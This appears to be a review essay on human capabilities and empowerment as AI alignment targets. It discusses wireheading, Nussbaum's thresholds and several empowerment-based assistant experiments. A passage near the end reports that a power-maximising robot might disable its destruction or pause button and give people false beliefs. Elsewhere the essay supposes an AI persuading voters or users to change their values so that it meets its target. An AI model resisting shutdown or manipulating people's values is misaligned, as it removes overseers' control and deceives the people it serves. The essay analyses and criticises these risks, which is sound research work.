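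van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, make a similar argument about doctors. They prefer to speak of "skill reallocation": when a tool takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to something else, such as examining the whole bowel wall. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing, faulty or misleading. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. In a reply to the letters, Budzyń and two of his co-authors described their own study as hypothesis-generating.

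Some arithmetic shows what such records could be used for. Let *b* be the detection rate before AI, *a* the rate with it, *u* the later rate without it, and *p* the share of examinations in which the AI is working. The overall rate is then

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*u*,

and it exceeds *b* only if *p* is greater than (*b* − *u*)/(*a* − *u*). Suppose that doctors found adenomas in 28 per cent of patients before AI, and now find them in 35 per cent with it and 22 per cent without it. The AI then has to be working in more than 6/13 of examinations, or about 46 per cent, for patients to be better off on average. With the Polish figures no value of *p* would be enough, because the rate with AI was also below the old one (though, as we saw, the AI may not have been the reason).

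Averages can hide who bears the loss, as they can in flood assessments. If the AI works nine days out of ten, patients as a whole gain, but those who come on the tenth day face a higher risk than if no one had bought it, and they can't know which day it is. One person's skill can also be part of another person's capability. A doctor who no longer finds small adenomas unaided may not miss the skill, since the AI does the tedious part, but her patients' opportunity to avoid cancer depends on that skill.

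The Turkish students are in a different position from the sailor and the doctor. An adult who stops doing long division has more or less decided that she can do without it, but a fifteen-year-old who never learns algebra hasn't made that choice, and may find at twenty that she can't study engineering. This is the reason Nussbaum gives for making school compulsory. The tool also can't fully replace the skill, because a student who has never worked through a proof is badly placed to notice when a chatbot gets one wrong. This second argument becomes weaker as models make fewer mistakes, but the argument about her later choices doesn't.

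People value using some skills for their own sake, and even a perfect tool can't replace that. An older woman might like to cook for her friends. A machine that made the same dinner would still leave her well fed and in company, but it would take away something she wanted to do herself. For a neighbour who finds cooking a chore, the same machine would be pure gain. A researcher can't distinguish the two women by their test scores and has to ask them what they care about. They may not know which skills they have lost, so the researcher would also have to switch off their meal planner for an evening and see whether they can still make dinner.

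## Human capabilities as an alignment target

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers, its users or humanity intend or have reason to want. If a system only answers questions, its developers can leave most of the aims to the user. But a system that acts for people over months, often without instructions, needs a more general aim. Capabilities seem to avoid a weakness shared by the two obvious candidates, happiness and satisfied preferences.

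### The wireheading argument

Wireheading means raising the measure of someone's wellbeing directly, for instance by altering their feelings, without improving their life. The case for capabilities starts from this danger:

1. An AI that maximises a measure of happiness or satisfied preferences will use whatever method raises the measure most.
2. Changing the person is one such method. A drug can make people happier, and persuasion can replace a wish that is hard to satisfy with an easy one.
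3. So the AI can succeed while the person's life stays the same or gets worse.
4. A capability is a real opportunity, and making people feel better does not supply it.
5. So an AI that aims at capabilities cannot succeed in this way, which makes capabilities a safer target.

Happiness is a more vulnerable alignment target than preference satisfaction. A drug that makes a woman feel befriended could make her happy, but it wouldn't satisfy her preference for having friends. To satisfy that, an AI would have to find her some friends or persuade her to stop wanting them. A defender of preference satisfaction could rule out such persuasion by counting only the preferences she had before the AI began to influence her. That works over a week, but over twenty years people change their minds for good reasons, and the AI would still be serving preferences she had outgrown.

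Milder versions of the problem can occur without a powerful AI. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) points out that users may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to understanding. A chatbot trained on their ratings would learn to give them flattery and quick answers.

The fourth premise needs a qualification, because capabilities also depend on what a person is like. Teaching someone to read or treating her depression changes her and expands her capabilities. A capability target therefore can't forbid changes to people, but it has to distinguish changes that give them new opportunities from changes that only make them content with the ones they have.

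The conclusion also holds only for a system that aims at capabilities themselves. An AI trained to raise scores on the ICECAP-A, the questionnaire that asks people what they are able to do, could succeed by convincing people that they can do more than they actually can.

### Four test cases

Suppose an AI keeps a man in a pleasant house with a locked door. He has good food and plenty of films, and doesn't want to leave. An AI that maximised his happiness or satisfied his preferences would have no reason to unlock the door, and might have a reason to keep it locked if he would be less happy outside. Judged by his capabilities, he is badly off, since he can't move freely, find work or take part in politics. An AI that aimed to protect those capabilities would have to unlock the door, but if he then stayed, as a monk stays in a monastery, it would have no reason to push him out. The argument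 for capabilities as an alignment target is strongest in cases like this, because nobody has to decide whether his contentment is an adaptive preference.

An AI that maximised happiness would put a pleasure drug in the water supply. One that aimed at capabilities could only offer it, because central capabilities are freedoms that people "may or may not exercise" (Nussbaum, quoted by Ratti). If the drug is addictive, taking it destroys later options, and an AI that looked far enough ahead would count that loss. If it is harmless and easy to give up, an AI that aimed at capabilities would rate a town where everyone takes it all day the same as a town where nobody does. Some readers will think that this respects people's choices, and others that it misses something terrible. Ratti and Graves accept that not every expansion of capabilities brings more flourishing.

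Suppose an AI companion talks a woman out of caring about her friends. She could still phone them, so her opportunities haven't changed. An AI that aimed only at capabilities would neither gain nor lose by doing this. If it also had a commercial goal, such as keeping her as a customer, the capability target might not stop it from doing this. Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities offers some protection, because it includes practical reason, which secret manipulation damages.

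Sen's version is more vulnerable to a form of wireheading. It counts the options that people have reason to value, and if an AI judges this by what they currently value, it can raise the score by changing their values. For example, in a town with a casino and little else, it could persuade the residents to value gambling.

In the last case, an AI gives a village ten thousand free online courses in a language that nobody there can read. The definition correctly counts this as no gain in capability, because the villagers lack a conversion factor, the ability to read the language. But a developer who trained the AI on the number of courses it provided would still reward it. Options can also be useless because there are too many of them, even if each one would be easy to use on its own.

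### Nussbaum's list as a set of thresholds

A developer building a capability target could start with Nussbaum's ten central capabilities and tell the system to bring everyone up to the threshold for each. London and Heidari point out that this avoids the trade-offs a single scale of utility would allow.

Thresholds also seem safer than maximising because the system can finish. An AI that maximises health always has a reason to test, treat and monitor people a little more, while one that only has to bring them up to a decent level can stop there. However, the system can never be certain that everyone is above the threshold, so it could keep spending resources to raise the probability from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent. Developers would have to specify what probability is enough. Since no country yet meets Nussbaum's standard, the system would also have a great deal to do before it could stop.

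Until then, it needs a rule for choosing whom to help. Suppose an AI can provide ten more hours of care a week. Nine people are each one hour short of what they need, and a tenth is ten hours short. If the AI maximises the number of people above the threshold, it helps the nine and leaves the tenth person nine hours short. If it always helps whoever is furthest below, it spends at least nine hours on the tenth person, and at most one person reaches the threshold. Nussbaum holds that people who need more should get more, which favours the second rule but doesn't settle how many others should wait.

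The list gives no guidance above the thresholds. An AI could secure the minimum for everyone and keep all remaining wealth and power for itself or its owner. The best protection against this is the tenth capability, control over one's environment, which includes taking part in political decisions. How much protection it gives depends on whether its threshold requires real influence or just a vote.

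The ten capabilities can also conflict. During an epidemic, a quarantine protects life and health but restricts free movement, which Nussbaum lists under bodily integrity. Because she rules out trade-offs between capabilities, every action available to a system that followed her strictly would be wrong. Its developers would still have to decide what it should do, since doing nothing is one of those actions. They couldn't avoid the conflict by dropping a capability from the list, because on Ratti and Graves' reading, people may add capabilities but can't remove any without violating human dignity.

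Nussbaum leaves the threshold for each capability to democratic debate in each country, so a company that sells one system in a hundred countries would need a hundred sets of thresholds. Few countries have held such a debate, so the company would probably choose the thresholds itself. An AI that can influence the debate creates a worse problem, because it could meet its target by persuading voters to accept lower thresholds. The thresholds therefore have to come from a process that the system cannot affect, which is difficult if voters use the system every day.

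### Has anyone tried the list?

Nobody appears to have trained an AI system on Nussbaum's list or tested one against all ten capabilities. Zhong and colleagues used eight of them to interpret how people reacted to existing tools for answering sexual health questions. Williams and Wen used the list to classify research papers.

The nearest thing to such a test is the Flourishing AI Benchmark, introduced in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025). It scores chatbots' replies from 0 to 100 on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The benchmark resembles Nussbaum's theory in one respect: it sets a minimum for every dimension. A model has to score at least 90 on all seven, and none of the models tested in 2025 did. But that minimum is a demanding target for chatbots, unrelated to what a person is entitled to. The dimensions also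 differ from her list, since they include happiness and leave out play, bodily integrity and political control.

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) reports that the 28 models in the original evaluation scored between the high 40s and the high 80s, and did better on factual and practical dimensions than on those involving values. It introduces a Christian version of the benchmark, partly because the models showed little ability to reason from a particular worldview. The same replies could presumably score well on one version and badly on the other, so whoever chooses the account of flourishing largely decides what counts as an aligned model. Both versions score replies to single messages and don't measure whether anyone's life improved.

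### Counting reachable futures

Some AI researchers avoid choosing capabilities altogether and give the system a measure called empowerment, which three researchers, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, introduced in 2005. In this technical sense, empowerment measures how much someone's actions can influence what happens next. For a person in situation *s*, it is

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*), where *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*) = *H*(*S*′ | *s*) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*, *s*).

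*A* stands for the person's actions and *S*′ for the situation that results. The first *H* is an observer's uncertainty about the result before seeing what the person does, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference *I*, known as mutual information, shows how much the actions determine the result, and "max" means we use the mix of actions that makes *I* largest. If a lift's buttons do nothing and it stops at random, a man inside may end up on any floor, but his empowerment is zero because he has no influence over which one.

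If actions fully determine the result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of situations the person can reach. Suppose an older woman with a robot assistant can reach eight rooms in her building, including a clinic. Her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because three yes-or-no choices are enough to pick out one room. If the robot then blocks the way to the clinic and clears the way to two cupboards, she can reach nine places. Her empowerment rises to log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, although she has lost access to medical care.

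This loss would count immediately under Nussbaum's list. A defender of empowerment could reply that the robot should look further ahead, because without treatment the woman may lose her mobility and be unable to reach most of the rooms. This reply works if the clinic treats her hips, but not if it only relieves her pain.

The measure resists ordinary wireheading, since a drug that makes the woman happy leaves the number of rooms unchanged. But this depends on what the developers include in a "situation". If they include her moods, access to drugs that each produce a different mood would increase her empowerment.

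### Experiments with empowering assistants

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) added human empowerment to an assistant's other rewards and were, as far as they knew, the first to use the idea successfully with real people. In a simulation, blocks trapped a person on a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. When four blocks surrounded the person, the empowering assistant cleared the way to the goal in all 100 trials, taking 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that tried to infer the goal from two candidates also always succeeded when one of them was right, and needed only 2.57 steps. When neither was right, it succeeded in 55 per cent of trials and sometimes put a block on the goal.

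Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player tries to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each played 50 rounds with an ordinary software copilot and 50 with an empowering one. They landed successfully in 17 per cent of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the empowering one. Empowerment itself was too slow to compute, so the researchers roughly approximated it by the variety of positions the craft reached when it moved at random.

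The empowering copilot succeeded mainly by keeping the craft stable, and players' comments suggest that it left them less control over the side thrusters. They rated their overall control higher with it, but the difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight in training, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Hovering preserved the player's options but kept the player from ever landing, which was the player's only goal.

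Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the maximum in the formula with the influence people have when they act as they normally do. They called this "effective empowerment" and found a way to estimate it in larger settings. Their main test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A program that imitated human players played the human's role. The table shows the average scores of four assistants in three kitchens.

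| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the human's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new assistant performed best in all three kitchens, but the other two methods were weak competition. Random moves beat both of them in two kitchens and roughly matched the better one in the third. In one game, the new assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, following the human's lead even though it would have been more efficient to fill a second pot that was nearly full.

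Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough period, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain level of average success across the goals a person might have. The proof assumes that those goals are spread evenly over all situations and that the person can eventually reach every situation. Neither assumption holds for the woman who lost her clinic, since she cares much more about the clinic than about a cupboard and can't reach the clinic.

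They raise a related objection themselves. Having a child limits where a family can go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. The method cuts a finished program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the rest is. It then trains the assistant to write the longest stretch whose probability stays above a chosen threshold, and to stop there. Predictable text reveals little about what the programmer wants, so the assistant writes that part and leaves the next real decision to the programmer.

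In a simulation with 554 programming problems, a large language model played the human. With a small Llama model as the assistant, the new method more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the best alternative. Eighteen people then tried the new assistant and a standard one without knowing which was which, and 78 per cent said they would rather use the new one. It made fewer suggestions per person (about 208, compared with 333), but people accepted a larger share of them (8.1 per cent, compared with 6.2 per cent) and deleted less of what they had accepted.

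An assistant that stops at the right moment is clearly useful, but the study is weak evidence about capabilities. Its main result is a preference, and the researchers chose how far the assistant should go partly by asking pilot participants what they liked. All the coding problems came from programming competitions. The method also assumes that predictable code is not worth writing oneself, which may be wrong for a student who is still learning to write it.

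Each of these assistants served one person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to small simulated grids and measured whether the bystander had less influence than when the assistant moved at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

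| What the assistant can do | Assistant empowers the user | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Empowering the user did less damage than inferring the user's goal, especially when the assistant could do more. It still harmed the bystander in at least a quarter of layouts. Sometimes the assistant occupied the spot the bystander was trying to reach, and sometimes it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did not benefit the user.

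The researchers also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's influence in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. A capability theorist would also object to the sum, because it lets a large gain for the user make up for a bystander's loss.

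### A measure of human power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure of human power that comes closer to the capability approach, because it is based on the goals people can achieve and takes into account who has least. Heitzig and Potham considered London and Heidari's model but thought a list of fundamental capabilities would be difficult to compile, and that an AI would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply it.

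Let *V*ᵢ be the probability that a person would achieve goal *i* if she had that goal. With the setting that Heitzig and Potham recommend, her power is

*W* = log₂(*V*₁² + *V*₂² + … + *V*ₙ²).

Squaring the probabilities favours options that people can rely on. A choice between two certain outcomes gives log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes, gives log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The older measure of empowerment gives 1 bit in both cases.

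The probabilities also account for human error, which partly solves the problem of options that nobody can use. If people make more mistakes when they have more options, adding options eventually reduces their power. The best number of options is about *e*^β − 1, where β measures how reliably a person picks the option she wants, or about six when β = 2.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), which cites Sen's approach as its inspiration, derives much of the measure from axioms. One axiom requires that a person's power depend only on how many goals she can achieve and how reliably, not on which goals they are. The measure therefore still rises from 3 bits to 3.17 for the woman who loses the clinic and gains two cupboards. This fault is deliberate, because Heitzig and Potham want an AI that never has to guess what people care about.

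To compare outcomes for a group, the robot adds up 2^(−*W*) for everyone, where *W* is a person's amount of choice in bits, and tries to keep the total low. Someone with 3 bits contributes 1/8, someone with 1 bit contributes 1/2, and someone with no choice contributes 1. If two people each have at least 1 bit, no gain to one of them can justify taking away the other's last choice between two options. A large enough gain to someone who had no choice could justify it. This protection resembles one of Nussbaum's thresholds, but it is much weaker. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, for a total of 1.5. If the robot takes away one person's last choice and raises the other two to 3 bits, the total falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, which counts as an improvement.

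Heitzig and Potham include a parameter that strengthens this protection. Raising it from 1 to 20 would protect a person's last choice against gains to a million others who each have at least 1 bit of power, but the robot's decisions would then depend almost entirely on the people with the least power. The protected choice could also be trivial, such as a choice between two cupboards.

They tested the 2025 version in one small grid, where a locked door separated a person from the rest of the space. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The test shows that the method can produce helpful behaviour, but it couldn't reveal the problem with the clinic, because every open square counted equally as a possible goal. The 2026 paper contains no experiments.

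The theory predicts some attractive behaviour. If people give a mistaken order 10 per cent of the time, the robot does best to ask for one confirmation. After a small deduction for the delay, this raises the chance that they get what they meant from about 0.89 to 0.96. The robot would also give someone the means of self-harm only if it expected them not to use it. It might therefore give the pleasure drug to one neighbour and withhold an addictive one from another, based on its own prediction.

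Other predictions are alarming. The robot would usually let people pause it, but it would disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently end its help. If it rated its help highly enough, it might disable the pause button too. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them achieve more of their goals. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as the robot measures it. This is too generous, because people most need to switch off a robot that overestimates how much it helps them, and that overestimate would keep it running. Losing control of such a machine would also in itself be a loss of control over one's environment, which is one of the capabilities on Nussbaum's list.

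### Positive Alignment

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They argue that a system can satisfy every safety rule and still be of little help to anyone. They call the existing focus on avoiding harm "negative alignment" and compare it to psychology when the field studied mental illness but not yet wellbeing.

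The paper recommends combining four families of theories about what makes a life good: pleasure, satisfied desires, goods that matter whether or not people want them, and the development of human excellence. Nussbaum's list is closest to the third, but she asks society to secure opportunities, whereas theories of that kind usually concern the goods people end up with.

This breadth lets people with different philosophies support the programme, but it also weakens the protection against wireheading. If pleasure counts toward the target, a system can gain by changing how people feel, which may be easier than improving their relationships. Requiring an adequate level of each element would help. The paper instead proposes leaving such choices to individuals and communities, who should be able to decide what a system pursues on their behalf. It distinguishes guidance that people have agreed to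 from goals that experts impose on them. This answers the worry about paternalism well, but a person whose values an AI has already altered may agree to almost anything.

Laukkonen and colleagues come closest to the capability approach when they discuss measurement. They criticise benchmarks that use single questions and ask for studies that follow people over time. They suggest judging a system by whether it helps someone finish a task and build the skills to do it alone later. This would catch some of the losses that satisfaction ratings miss. They offer a research agenda and do not claim to have a complete solution.

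### Do preferences come back in?

The clinic example suggests a general objection. To choose a clinic over two cupboards, an AI needs a standard by which the clinic is more valuable. If that standard comes from what people want, the AI relies on preferences again, with all their problems. Otherwise, someone has to impose a view of what matters.

Even if every option counts equally, someone must decide which differences make two options distinct. Suppose a developer treats the two cupboards as one option, "storage space". The woman then has eight options after losing the clinic, and her empowerment stays at 3 bits instead of rising, although nothing in the building has changed. Heitzig and Potham expect to derive the set of possible goals from language models trained on data about what people in general want.

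They also describe a compromise in which the AI learns which goals are likely and gives them more weight. This explicitly brings preferences back. If each ordinary room counts 1, the clinic 3 and a cupboard 0.1, the woman's total falls from 10 to 7.2 when she loses the clinic, or from 3.32 to 2.85 in bits. These weights are invented, but any similar ones would give the right answer.

One reply is that preferences are less dangerous in this role. They help decide which opportunities the AI should protect, but they don't measure its success, so the AI gains nothing by making the woman content without a clinic. This is right as long as the AI can't change the weights. If it keeps learning the weights from people it talks to every day, it could teach those people to value cupboards. Developers could take the weights from people the system hasn't influenced, or have a public body set them and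 review them every few years.

Defenders of Nussbaum's list can add that thresholds require less agreement than weights do. Two people may disagree about whether health matters twice or ten times as much as play, but still agree that nobody should lose access to a doctor. An AI would need only that shared judgement to decide to keep the clinic open. It would need more to choose between two good uses of an empty room, but it could leave that choice to the residents.

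This suggests using capabilities to limit what an AI may do while it follows people's instructions, rather than as the quantity it maximises. Heitzig and Potham mention one such rule, that human power must never fall below its starting level, but warn that it may be impossible to satisfy. If the woman has an illness that will weaken her whatever the robot does, every action breaks the rule. The robot could instead compare her prospects with what they would be without its help, much as Yang and colleagues compare a bystander's influence under two assistants. Yang and colleagues could run both versions of their simulation, but someone would have to estimate how the woman would have managed without the robot.
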